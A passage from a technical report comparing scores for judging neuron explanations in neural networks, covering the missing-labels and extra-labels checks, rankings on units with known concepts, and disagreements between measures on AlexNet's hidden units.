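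Oikarinen and colleagues report that Spearman's score depends largely on inputs where the concept is absent and the neuron is inactive. Spearman came last in their comparison on units with known concepts, averaging 0.09 over ten set-ups, against 0.88 for Pearson. Part of the gap may come from how they handled ties. Averaging tied ranks would make the two scores identical for on-off units, but their simulations with such units gave different results for Pearson and Spearman. The ceiling is a problem with any treatment of ties, but 0.09 probably understates what a careful implementation could do on sparse features.

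### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity leaves out the step of subtracting the means:

cosine = Σ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ ÷ (√(Σ *a*ᵢ²) × √(Σ *c*ᵢ²)).

Subtracting each list's mean before computing cosine similarity gives Pearson correlation. When most activations and labels are zero, both means are small, so the two scores are nearly equal. If both lists contain only 0s and 1s, cosine similarity is exactly √(precision × recall), the value that phi approaches for rare concepts. A, B and C have cosine similarities of 0.60, 0.32 and 0.32.

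They come apart when a unit's average activation is far from zero. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this with a concept-bottleneck model, a network that first predicts concepts people have labelled and then bases its final answer on those predictions. Theirs had learned 112 concepts describing birds, such as wing colour, with one neuron for each. They added 1 to every activation and measured again how consistently each score ranked correct pairs above incorrect ones. In their table of results, cosine fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443, while Pearson stayed at 0.8883 and none of the other scores changed. (The text of the paper gives the fall as 99.07% to 0.93%.)

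Adding a constant to every activation favors labels that cover many inputs. If the constant is 1 in the worked example, A scores 0.16, B 0.34 and C 0.06, while a label present on every input scores 0.995. The shift needn't change what the network does, because adjusting the next layer's biases, the constants added to its sums, can cancel it. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson correlation instead.

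## Test a score by removing or adding labels

Several scores can favour a concept that is far too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two checks for this weakness. They take a unit and its correct concept, randomly remove or add labels for that concept, and see whether the score falls.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels checks

The *missing-labels check* changes each 1 label to 0 with probability 1/2, as if the description were too narrow. The *extra-labels check* changes each 0 to 1 with a small probability, chosen so that the number of 1s doubles on average, as if the description were too broad. For a concept present in 100 of 10,000 images, the missing-labels check leaves about 50 labelled images, and the extra-labels check adds labels to about 100 of the other 9,900.

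Each score is rescaled so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1. This halves changes in Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A score counts as falling on a unit if it drops by more than 0.001 on this scale. A score passes if it falls on more than 90% of units in both checks, for real units and for simulated ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues argue that most real mistakes resemble one of these two changes. A label is too narrow if it names only one of several unrelated concepts that the unit responds to. It is too broad if it says "bird" when the unit responds only to flying birds. It is also too broad if it names a concept shared by all the inputs that activate the unit most, but many other inputs with that concept leave the unit inactive.

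The real units come from eight settings:

- 1,400 outputs of an ImageNet classifier, 400 of them for broader categories, and 2,048 hidden units of another ImageNet classifier;
- 365 outputs and 512 hidden units of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes from the Places365 collection;
- 112 neurons for bird concepts in a concept-bottleneck model, and 112 linear probes for the same concepts in CLIP, an image-and-text model;
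- the outputs of two language models, GPT-2-small and GPT-2-XL, that predict the 500 most common tokens.

Hidden units, unlike output units, have no known concept, so Oikarinen and colleagues assigned each one the concept with the highest IoU at a top-0.5% threshold. This choice probably helps IoU, because it picks concepts that apply to about as many inputs as activate the unit.

Each simulated unit is either on or off, and its activity matches a concept perfectly. The units' activation rates are 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and each result comes from 1,000 runs with 500,000 inputs.

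### Which scores pass

The table shows the share of units, or of simulated runs, for which each score fell. It uses this report's definitions of precision and recall, which are the reverse of the paper's.

| Score | Missing labels, real | Extra labels, real | Missing labels, simulated | Extra labels, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
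| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| AUPRC, simulation | 95.6% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| AUPRC, classification | 99.2% | 95.6% | 100% | 89.5% |
| Balanced accuracy, simulation | 98.7% | 53.7% | 100% | 60% |
| Balanced accuracy, classification | 64.2% | 99.5% | 60% | 100% |
| ROC area, simulation | 95.0% | 59.2% | 100% | 60% |
| ROC area, classification | 52.8% | 100.0% | 60% | 100% |
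| Difference in means | 59.8% | 99.3% | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 60% | 69.7% |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1% | 49.2% | 67.2% | 44.1% |

Of the 18 scores tested, only the top five in the table pass. The table leaves out three of the 18. Two of these, Pearson and Spearman correlation on samples that contain many strong activations, fail. The third, weighted pointwise mutual information, adds up the logarithms of the labels on the active inputs and subtracts a penalty for common concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues call its result inconclusive because it depends on the size of the penalty.

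Deleting labels at random leaves recall unchanged on average, but a single deletion moves it slightly up or down, so recall falls on nearly half of the real units by chance. A share near 50% therefore doesn't mean that a score works half the time. Simulated units have a recall of exactly 1 before and after the deletion, so their share is 0%.

Precision can't fall in the extra-labels check, because adding labels never reduces the number of active inputs labeled with the concept. Most human studies measure only precision or something close to it, and Oikarinen and colleagues know of none that used a score that passes the checks.

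A score that passes and one that fails can favour different labelling methods. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) presents a method in which a language model proposes labels for a unit and an image generator makes pictures of each one. The method keeps the label whose pictures activate the unit most on average. On two networks trained on Places365, LINE beat an earlier method, Describe-and-Dissect, on the difference in means and on classification-direction ROC area (0.93 against 0.85, and 0.94 against 0.84). Both scores fail the missing-labels check. Describe-and-Dissect scored higher on Pearson correlation, which passes (0.064 against 0.051, and 0.057 against 0.036).

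However, the checks may not explain the reversal. The correlations used SigLIP's estimates as labels, while the other two scores used generated images. LINE also chooses labels by mean activation, which gives it an advantage on the difference in means.

### What happens to an ideal unit

We can calculate the size of each fall for a unit that matches its concept perfectly. Let *g* be the base rate, which here equals the activation rate. Before we change any labels, a share *g* of the inputs is in the "both" cell, a share 1 − *g* is in "neither", and every score is 1.

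Deleting half of the labels moves a share *g* ÷ 2 from "both" to "unit only":

- IoU becomes (*g* ÷ 2) ÷ *g* = 0.5, a fall of 0.5.
- Balanced accuracy in the simulation direction becomes ½ × (0.5 + 1) = 0.75, a fall of 0.25. Half of the active inputs now lack a label, and all the inactive ones are still correct.

Doubling the labels moves a share *g* from "neither" to "concept only":

- IoU becomes *g* ÷ 2*g* = 0.5, again a fall of 0.5.
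- Balanced accuracy in the simulation direction becomes ½ × [1 + (1 − 2*g*) ÷ (1 − *g*)], a fall of *g* ÷ (2(1 − *g*)).

The same steps give the other scores. The AUPRC rows use the formulas for on-off units and binary labels.

| Score | Fall when half the labels go | Fall when the labels double |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AUPRC, simulation | 0.5 × (1 − *g*) | 0.5 |
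| AUPRC, classification | 0.5 | 0.5 − *g* |
| Balanced accuracy, simulation | 0.25 | *g* ÷ (2(1 − *g*)) |
| Balanced accuracy, classification | *g* ÷ (2(2 − *g*)) | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | *g* ÷ 2 | *g* |

Phi, the correlation between two on-off lists, falls by 1 − √((1 − *g*) ÷ (2 − *g*)) when half the labels are removed and by 1 − √((1 − 2*g*) ÷ (2(1 − *g*))) when the number of labels doubles. Both falls approach 0.29 as *g* approaches 0, or 0.15 on the scale the checks use.

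Classification-direction AUPRC does poorly on common concepts rather than rare ones. At an activation rate of 49.9%, doubling the labels covers nearly every input, and the score falls by only 0.001, which is exactly the cut-off. The fall was large enough to count in only 47.7% of those runs, which lowered the average to 89.5%. The score's weakest result on real units in the extra-labels check was 73.8%, on the linear probes for birds, whose concepts are fairly common.

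### Why rare concepts cause the failures

When the concept is rare, balanced accuracy divides the errors by the size of a very large class, as in the worked example. In the simulation direction, it divides the errors from extra labels by the number of inactive inputs. In the classification direction, it divides the errors from missing labels by the number of unlabelled inputs. The score therefore falls less as *g* gets smaller.

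The formula also shows where the 0.001 cut-off takes effect. For an ideal unit, *g* ÷ (2(1 − *g*)) exceeds 0.001 only if *g* is above about 0.2%. This predicts the results on real units well:

| Units | Base rate of each concept | Fall for an ideal unit | Share of real units on which the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet outputs, single classes | 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0% |
| Places365 outputs | about 0.27% | 0.0014 | 99.4% |
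| Bird concepts, both settings | at least 5% | at least 0.026 | 100% |

Balanced accuracy passes the extra-labels check on birds because Oikarinen and colleagues kept only concepts present in at least 5% of the images. The classification version also passes the missing-labels check on birds, where the score falls for 100% and 98.1% of units. On Places365, the simulation version passes the cut-off mainly because the classifier has 365 classes instead of 1,000. Someone who tested it only on that classifier's outputs would conclude that it handles broad labels well.

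The language models fit the same pattern. In the extra-labels check, balanced accuracy fell for just under 10% of their outputs, probably the ones for tokens that make up more than about 0.2% of the text.

### Weak results behind the averages

The figures for real units are averages over the eight settings, and three of the five passing scores missed the 90% threshold in one setting. In the missing-labels check on the Places365 outputs, IoU and F1 each fell on only 56.8% of units, and simulation-direction AUPRC fell on 84.4%. Oikarinen and colleagues state on their project page that a passing score falls at least 90% of the time "in each setting". Only Pearson correlation and cosine similarity meet that stricter rule, with lowest results in any setting of 97.5% and 97.2%, respectively.

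IoU's weak result is consistent with the fall of 0.5 for an ideal unit, because a real unit's IoU depends on a threshold. Suppose a strict threshold leaves a unit active on only four images, all from a class of 100. Its IoU is 4 ÷ 100 = 0.04. Deleting half the labels leaves about 50, and on average two of the four active images keep theirs, so IoU becomes 2 ÷ 52 = 0.038. It barely changes because the intersection halves and the union shrinks by nearly half. If three of the four active images keep their labels, IoU rises to 3 ÷ 51 = 0.059.

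Some of the thresholds were probably this strict, because Oikarinen and colleagues tuned them to help each score pick out correct concepts. On the ImageNet outputs, removing half the labels lowered precision on 97% of units, and removing a quarter lowered it on 75%. These figures fit units with about five active images each, since the chance that all five keep their labels is 3% when half the labels are removed and 24% when a quarter are.

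For most results, Oikarinen and colleagues altered each unit's labels only once, to save computation. Averaging over several random draws reduces the effect of chance. With three draws, precision fell on all the ImageNet outputs, and with 100 draws, IoU's result rose from 95.4% to 97.2%. No verdicts changed in that setting.

### How large a fall should count

The cut-off of 0.001 matters more for balanced accuracy than for the scores that pass the checks. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the checks on the ImageNet outputs with cut-offs of 0.0001 and 0.01.

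| Score and check | Cut-off 0.0001 | Cut-off 0.001 | Cut-off 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, simulation, extra labels | 99.8% | 23.1% | 3.8% |
| ROC area, simulation, extra labels | 84.8% | 29.3% | 11.6% |
| Accuracy, extra labels | 99.9% | 61.5% | 6.3% |
| IoU, missing labels | 96.7% | 95.4% | 92.5% |
| Pearson correlation, missing labels | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Simulation-direction balanced accuracy would pass both checks in this setting with the smallest cut-off. It changes in the right direction, but by too little to pass with a larger one. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, 2022) proves that balanced accuracy rises whenever a single disagreement between two lists is corrected, provided that neither list is all 0s or all 1s. IoU, F1 and accuracy also have this property. Precision and recall lack a more basic property,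 since each can reach its maximum when the two lists differ. If any fall in the score counted, however small, precision and recall would each fail a check on an ideal unit, but balanced accuracy and accuracy would not.

The direction is also right for imperfect units. Let *b* be the base rate, *P* the precision and *s* the share of inactive inputs without the label. Each unlabelled input gains a label with probability *q* = *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), so on average *P* rises by *q*(1 − *P*) and *s* falls by *qs*. Balanced accuracy is the average of *P* and *s*, so its expected fall is

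½ × *q* × (*P* + *s* − 1).

The last factor is informedness in the simulation direction, which is positive for any label that does better than chance.

Oikarinen and colleagues reply that the exact cut-off isn't important in theory. Under their alternative definition, a score passes if it falls on ideal units by at least some fixed amount, however small, at every activation rate. F1 passes because it always falls by a third. Accuracy fails because its fall approaches 0 as the unit becomes less active. Simulation-direction balanced accuracy fails the extra-labels check for the same reason. With a cut-off of 0.0001, it would pass at an activation rate of 0.1% but fail at 0.01%, where the fall is 0.00005.

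This reply is convincing because a tiny penalty is easy to outweigh when labels compete. For an ideal unit that is active on 1% of inputs, doubling the number of labeled inputs lowers balanced accuracy by 0.005, the same amount as leaving out 1% of the active inputs. Therefore, a label that covers twice as many inputs as it should ties with one that is almost perfect.

Balanced accuracy still fails the test when a different number of labels is added. On the ImageNet outputs, its score fell for 9% of units when the labels increased by a third, 24% when they doubled and 64% when they tripled.

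### Real categories instead of random changes

Wrong descriptions are rarely random. Someone labeling a unit that detects one breed of dog is more likely to call it "dog" by mistake than to choose a label that covers the breed plus a random set of other images. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the checks with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy by meaning. For each of the 1,000 single ImageNet classes, they replaced the correct label with the smallest category that contains it. For each of the 400 broader categories, they replaced it with the largest category within it.

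| Score | Extra labels: random | Extra labels: WordNet | Missing labels: random | Missing labels: WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| IoU | 100% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| AUPRC, simulation | 100% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Balanced accuracy, simulation | 0% | 64.5% | 99.5% | 97.4% |
| Balanced accuracy, classification | 100% | 99.8% | 29.0% | 37.4% |
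| ROC area, simulation | 17.5% | 52.1% | 99.2% | 97.1% |

They call the results essentially identical. The verdicts on these scores do match, but the percentages differ, with simulation-direction balanced accuracy rising from 0% to 64.5%. This is probably because a WordNet category can contain many ImageNet classes, while the random change only doubles the labels. For an ideal unit, balanced accuracy falls by more than 0.001 once the broader label covers three classes. Balanced accuracy therefore detects some very broad labels, but it still misses the mistake on about a third of the units.

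### Passing is necessary, not sufficient

Oikarinen and colleagues say that failing a check is a reason not to rely on a score alone, but that a score that passes isn't necessarily a good one.

One gap in the missing-labels check is that it deletes labels at random, regardless of activation strength. Take the unit with an activation of 50 on one of its concept's ten inputs and 1 on the other nine, out of 1,000 inputs. Its Pearson correlation with the correct label is 0.37. Deleting five of the ten labels at random lowers this to about 0.26 on average, as the check requires. But deleting the nine labels on the weaker activations raises it to 0.998, so a search for the label with the highest correlation would choose this reduced label over the correct one.

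A score can also pass both checks and still rank poor labels badly. Gösgens and colleagues propose *symmetric balanced accuracy*, the arithmetic mean of balanced accuracy in the two directions. For an ideal unit, it falls by at least 0.125 in both checks, whatever the activation rate. But it has the same weakness as the harmonic mean of the two directions. For the unit that is active on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs, a label that applies to just one of the active inputs scores 0.75, while a label with a precision and recall of 0.3 scores 0.65. The checks don't reveal this because they don't compare two wrong labels with each other, only a correct label with a spoiled version of it.

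The checks also don't test whether a score has a constant chance level, a property that Gösgens and colleagues consider especially important and that IoU and F1 lack.

Klotz and colleagues instead compared trained sparse autoencoders with untrained ones. A score that is just as high for an untrained autoencoder can't show that training produced features that match human concepts. Of the scores they evaluated, only two reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. One was their method of matching concepts to groups of features. The other was TAPAScore, which summarizes their test that uses images differing in one attribute.

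## Test a score on units whose concept is known

The label checks compare a correct label only with a corrupted copy of itself, but a researcher labeling a unit usually has to choose among hundreds of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on units whose concept is known, to test whether each score ranks the correct concepts above all the others. Pearson correlation did best on average and beat IoU in every set-up. But most of the units came from output layers, where concepts are much easier to recognize than inside a network.

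### Ranking every pair of unit and concept

A unit's concept is known if someone trained the unit to track it. An image classifier has one output unit per class, and a language model has one per token in its vocabulary. Researchers also train concept-bottleneck neurons and linear probes on labels for chosen concepts.

The experiment has three steps:

1. Compute the score for every unit paired with every candidate concept. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, this gives about a million pairs, of which only one in 1,000 is correct.
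2. Sort all the pairs by score in a single list.
3. Compute the AUPRC of this list, with the correct pairs as the positives.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the result *meta-AUPRC*. It is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one. A random order gives about 1 divided by the number of candidates, which is 0.001 for ImageNet.

Because all units share one list, a score can have a meta-AUPRC below 1 even if it picks the right label for each unit. Suppose a dog unit scores 0.9 with "dog" and 0.5 with "cat", a car unit scores 0.4 with "car", and all other pairs score lower. Both units get the right label, but an incorrect pair ranks above a correct one, so meta-AUPRC is ½ × (1 + ⅔) = 0.83. The measure therefore rewards scores that are comparable across units. This matters more for finding which units in a layer have a good label than for labeling a single unit.

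Oikarinen and colleagues tuned the thresholds on 5% of the units. That is 50 units for the ImageNet classes but only about six for the 112 bird concepts, so the threshold for the birds may fit the remaining units badly.

### Averages over ten set-ups

The ten set-ups use six models. Four use the same ImageNet classifier, with or without 400 broader categories and with labels from either annotations or SigLIP. Two use a scene classifier, one with each kind of label. The other four use the concept-bottleneck model for birds, the linear probes for the same bird concepts, and two sizes of GPT-2.

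| Score | Average meta-AUPRC | Average rank out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.877 | 1.6 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | 2.3 |
| AUPRC, simulation | 0.841 | 3.9 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.814 | 6.7 |
| Balanced accuracy, classification | 0.809 | 7.1 |
| Recall | 0.804 | 7.9 |
| Weighted pointwise mutual information | 0.800 | 7.3 |
| Balanced accuracy, simulation | 0.798 | 7.3 |
| ROC area, simulation | 0.765 | 11.0 |
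| ROC area, classification | 0.757 | 10.9 |
| Accuracy | 0.722 | 10.8 |
| Difference in means | 0.695 | 8.8 |
| AUPRC, classification | 0.690 | 9.3 |
| Precision | 0.672 | 11.3 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.085 | 16.2 |

(The table leaves out the two correlations on samples with many strong activations. In the paper, the caption mentions eight settings, but the averages match the ten in the appendix.)

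Correlation scores higher than IoU in all ten set-ups, so its lead doesn't depend on how we average them. It also beats cosine similarity in seven, ties in two and loses in one. The order in the middle of the table is less certain, because the ImageNet classifier makes up two-fifths of the average. If the six models counted equally, correlation (0.86), cosine (0.85) and simulation-direction AUPRC (0.80) would still lead, but simulation-direction balanced accuracy (0.78) would overtake IoU and F1 (0.77).

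Two of the set-ups can't separate many of the scores. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes and annotated labels, eight of the 17 entries have the same result, 0.9989. Every class covers 0.1% of the images, and the top-share rule makes every unit active on the same number of images. All the two-by-two tables then have the same row and column totals, so the "both" cell determines the other three. Precision, recall, IoU, accuracy and both versions of balanced accuracy rise as that cell grows, so they sort the pairs in the same order. The scene classifier with annotated labels gives a similar result, with seven entries at 0.964.

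Some of the reported gaps must also come from how the scores were computed, not from the scores themselves. With 0-1 labels, ROC area in the simulation direction equals balanced accuracy at the same threshold, but the reported values on GPT-2-small are 0.81 for ROC area and 0.98 for balanced accuracy. The handling of ties may be the cause, as it may be for Spearman correlation, so the low averages for ROC area deserve some caution.

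### Adding 400 broader categories

The ImageNet classes don't overlap, so none of the original candidate labels is too broad or too narrow for a unit. Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories as both candidates and units. The results with annotated labels changed as follows.

| Score | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.9998 | 0.940 |
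| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 | 0.904 |
| AUPRC, simulation | 0.999 | 0.884 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Balanced accuracy, classification | 0.999 | 0.861 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.859 |
| Balanced accuracy, simulation | 0.999 | 0.746 |
| AUPRC, classification | 0.9999 | 0.113 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.083 |

Classification-direction AUPRC drops from first place to almost last. Common concepts have a higher baseline score in this direction, so a unit for one breed of dog can probably score higher with "animal" than many units do with their correct class. Precision fails because broadening a label can't lower it.

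A score that put all 1,000 single-class pairs at the top and all 400 broader pairs near the bottom would get about 1,000 ÷ 1,400 = 0.71 in the last column. Simulation-direction balanced accuracy is barely above that, and many pairs could be badly placed even at IoU's 0.876.

Recall does surprisingly well for a score that favours narrow labels, probably because the activation threshold is strict. If a unit for "dog" counts as active on only a few images, it covers a small part of any single breed, so no breed gets a high recall. The difference in means has the same bias but uses the full activations, and its result falls to 0.19. With a looser threshold, recall could therefore drop much more.

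Only the four ImageNet set-ups include a choice between one list of candidates and a longer one, and only two of those four contain broad categories. Among the tokens that GPT-2 predicts, for example, none is a broader category that includes another. On these tokens, precision beats IoU for both models (0.975 against 0.957, and 0.995 against 0.988), even though precision can't detect a label that is too broad. The set-ups with broad categories are a better guide than the averages for a researcher whose candidates range from "golden retriever" to "animal".

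### When a model supplies the labels

Correlation beats simulation-direction AUPRC in all seven set-ups with annotated labels but loses in all three with SigLIP labels.

| Set-up with SigLIP labels | AUPRC, simulation | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.987 | 0.974 |
| ImageNet with 400 broader categories | 0.751 | 0.703 |
| Scenes | 0.867 | 0.833 |

AUPRC applies a threshold to the unit's activations and uses only the order of the labels, while correlation uses the sizes of both activations and labels. With 0-1 labels, AUPRC is therefore computed from just a two-by-two table. SigLIP's graded estimates give a full precision-recall curve, but uneven estimates can hurt correlation.

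Suppose 10 of 1,000 images show a concept, and a unit's activation is 1 on those 10 and 0 on the rest. SigLIP's estimate is 0.9 for the two clearest images, 0.05 for the other eight and 0.001 for everything else. All 10 images rank above the rest, so AUPRC is 1. Correlation is only 0.54, because two images account for nearly all of the variation in SigLIP's estimates. This probably explains part of AUPRC's advantage. The tests covered only three set-ups, with two classifiers and one labelling model, so they can't establish a general rule.

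Adding the broader categories to the list also lowers correlation more with SigLIP labels (by 0.27) than with annotated labels (by 0.06). SigLIP may label "animal" less reliably than it labels a breed, in which case no score can recover the information missing from the labels.

### When the unit has not learned its concept

Every score does badly on the linear probes for birds. Results are much better on the concept-bottleneck model, which has neurons for the same 112 concepts.

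| Score | Concept-bottleneck neurons | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.888 | 0.468 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.899 | 0.407 |
| ROC area, classification | 0.896 | 0.375 |
| AUPRC, simulation | 0.671 | 0.298 |
| IoU or F1 | 0.639 | 0.279 |

The probes themselves are weaker. They classify 89.8% of the concept labels correctly, compared with 96.8% for the concept-bottleneck model. For a concept present in 10% of images, a probe that always answered "absent" would be right 90% of the time, so 89.8% may mean little. (The paper also contradicts itself about this set-up. Its list says that the labels came from annotations, but the heading of the results table says SigLIP.)

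A score can get a low meta-AUPRC here even if it is accurate, because the experiment counts a pair as correct if the probe was *meant* to detect the concept, whatever it learned. For example, birds with black wings often have black backs too, so a poor probe for black wings could match the labels for black backs better than its own. Scoring the black-back pair higher would then be accurate, but it would lower the meta-AUPRC.

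Each bird concept is present in at least 5% of the images. With concepts this common, classification-direction ROC area ranks second on the bottleneck neurons and third on the probes. It uses the full activations, and its preference for very narrow labels matters less when no candidate is rare. IoU and simulation-direction AUPRC have to use the same top share of activations for every unit, even though some concepts are much more common than others.

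### Output units and hidden units

Oikarinen and colleagues warn that output units may differ systematically from hidden ones and advise against relying too heavily on this ranking. They are more confident in the label checks, whose results they can derive mathematically. But the checks don't show which score is best for hidden units either, because the concept treated as "correct" for those units was the one with the highest IoU.

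There is good evidence that output units differ from hidden units. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activate units in AlexNet and asked people whether the images for each unit had an object, animal or place in common. People answered yes 71% of the time for output units, but only 22% and 21% for units in two hidden layers. At least 80% of the raters answered yes for 59% of the output units, compared with 4% and 3% of the units in the hidden layers.

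Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, left the output layer out of their analysis because its units have to respond to particular classes for the classifier to work. Hidden units don't have to, since they trained a small image classifier with a penalty on class selectivity and reduced the average selectivity of its units by a factor of about 2.5 without lowering its accuracy. A hidden unit may therefore have no correct label among the candidates, and the known-concept experiment doesn't test how a score handles that case.

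Correlation also had the benefit of output values between 0 and 1, without the extreme activations that can dominate it on hidden units.

### How far measures agree on AlexNet's hidden units

Gale and colleagues compared measures on hidden units directly, without knowing any unit's correct concept. Besides precision and informedness, they tested *class-mean selectivity*, which Morcos and colleagues had used in 2018. For the class with the highest mean activation, it is

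class-mean selectivity = (*m*₁ − *m*₀) ÷ (*m*₁ + *m*₀),

where *m*₁ is the mean activation on images of that class and *m*₀ the mean on all other images. If activations can't be negative, it is 0 when the two means are equal and 1 when only images of the class activate the unit. Unlike the difference in means, it doesn't change if we multiply all the activations by ten.

The hidden unit with the highest class-mean selectivity scored 0.94, but only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to the class, a precision of 0.11. Both can be true because class-mean selectivity ignores the base rate. A score of 0.94 means that *m*₁ is about 32 times *m*₀. But the class is one of 1,000, and if all classes are equally common, the other 999 together produce 999 ÷ (999 + 32) = 97% of the unit's total activation.

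In the other two hidden layers studied, the units with the highest class-mean selectivity had precisions of 0.01 and 0.05. In the output layer, where each unit's concept is known, the top unit had a class-mean selectivity of 0.99 and a precision of 1. The two measures therefore agreed in the output layer but not in the hidden layers, where researchers would need them.

Across the hidden units, the correlations between measures were positive but mostly weak.

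| | Class-mean selectivity | Recall at 95% precision | Maximum informedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Precision** | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| **Class-mean selectivity** | | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| **Recall at 95% precision** | | | 0.10 |

Recall at 95% precision is the share of a class's images that activate a unit above a threshold, where 95% of all images above that threshold belong to the class. These figures may understate how well the measures agree on a given unit and class, because a unit's best class can differ between measures. For example, one unit had its highest class-mean selectivity for "maypole" but its highest precision for "orangutan".

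Class-mean selectivity also barely distinguishes between labels. That unit scored 0.813 for "maypole" and 0.808 for "chainsaw". In each layer, the scores of the best and second-best classes differed by only about 0.02 or 0.03 on average.

Gale and colleagues constructed two artificial cases to show why. If only one image activates a unit, that image's class scores a perfect 1, although the unit misses every other image in the class. If a unit responds strongly to everything but slightly more to one class, that class can fill all the top places and still score only 0.06. Like cosine similarity, the second score depends on the unit's average activation, so adding a constant to the activations would change it.

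Precision can mislead in the same network. For one unit, 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But the data contained 1,241 images of monarchs, so a threshold that admitted only those 60 images gave a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of 0.09. Lowering the threshold until informedness reached its maximum of 0.82 captured most of the monarchs, but about 99% of the images above that threshold showed something else. No threshold makes this unit a good monarch detector, although its precision, its informedness and its class-mean selectivity of 0.92 could each suggest that it is one.

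They also examined units that *Network Dissection* had labelled as bus detectors in two other image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used 100,000 ImageNet images, including 300 from the three bus classes. In VGG-16, units with higher IoU generally had higher precision. But in the version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU, 0.11, had no buses among its top 100 images, while a unit with an IoU of 0.08 had 58.

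This comparison is indirect because the IoU values came from pixels in a different image collection. ImageNet also gives each picture only one class, so detecting a bus in the background of a picture labeled as something else counts as an error. The comparison is still a reason to check a label on a second dataset before trusting its IoU.

Gale and colleagues can show that the measures disagree, but not which one finds the right label, because they don't have units with known concepts. The known-concept experiment can show which one does, but mainly for output units, where the measures disagree less. Neither comparison establishes that correlation is the best score for a hidden neuron.

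Part of the difficulty may come from using neurons as units. Dey et al. (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, found that principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, were significantly more interpretable than neurons. They recommend using such directions rather than neurons to explain networks like AlexNet.

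### Replications and later use

A limited search found no independent replication of the known-concept ranking from 2025 or 2026, and no published dispute of it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, builds on the earlier comparison to examine how much the dataset affects a score and the label that score selects.

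Researchers still use different scores. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* searches for the formula with the highest IoU. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* reports Pearson correlation with SigLIP's estimates, as well as the area under the ROC curve and the mean activation on generated images. Simulation-direction AUPRC beat correlation in all three set-ups that used SigLIP labels, so it would have been the better-supported choice for that paper.

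## Score on a sample of inputs or on generated ones

Correlation, IoU and F1 depend on labels for the whole dataset, including the many inputs that leave the unit inactive. Labelling every input is often expensive, even though running the network on all of them is cheap. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers $0.06 to check 15 images for a concept on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. At that price, three ratings for each of the 50,000 images in their dataset would cost $600 to evaluate one proposed concept for one unit.

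Researchers therefore label only a sample, or generate new inputs from the label. Either shortcut can change which label scores highest. Large samples of three common kinds would give the following scores for the on-or-off unit that is active on 1,000 of 100,000 inputs.

| Label | Correlation, all inputs | Precision, active inputs only | Correlation, half active and half random | Accuracy, half active and half inactive |
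|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (partial match) | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| B (too broad) | 0.30 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| C (too narrow) | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.55 |

B has the lowest correlation on the full data and the highest score on every sample.

### Rating only the strongest activations

The cheapest method is to show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. Having three people rate each of fifteen images would cost $0.18 at the same price. This measures precision among those images, but it doesn't show whether the label is too broad.

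The result also holds only for the strongest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest in their comparison of scores that this limitation contributed to an "interpretability illusion" that Bolukbasi and colleagues reported in 2021 for the language model BERT. Some neurons looked interpretable from the inputs that activated them most in one dataset, but seemed to respond to something completely different in another.

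### Adding random inputs

Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations from an explanation. Here too, the work grows with the number of texts, because GPT-4 has to process each one. They correlated predicted and real activations on a sample that mixed strongly activating text with random text. Bricken and colleagues used the same kind of sample with Spearman correlation.

The random half can expose a label that is too broad, but it contains few of the inputs where such a label is wrong. In the full data, B is present on nine inactive inputs for every active one, whereas the mixed sample has about 11 active inputs for each of B's errors.

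Oikarinen and colleagues ran their extra-labels check on samples that each combined 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations with 25 random inputs. The simulated units matched their concepts perfectly before the check doubled the number of labels. After the doubling, correlation on all inputs fell in every run, but correlation on the samples often didn't fall.

| Activation rate | Runs in which the sampled correlation fell | Chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs gains a label |
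|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.6% | 22.2% |
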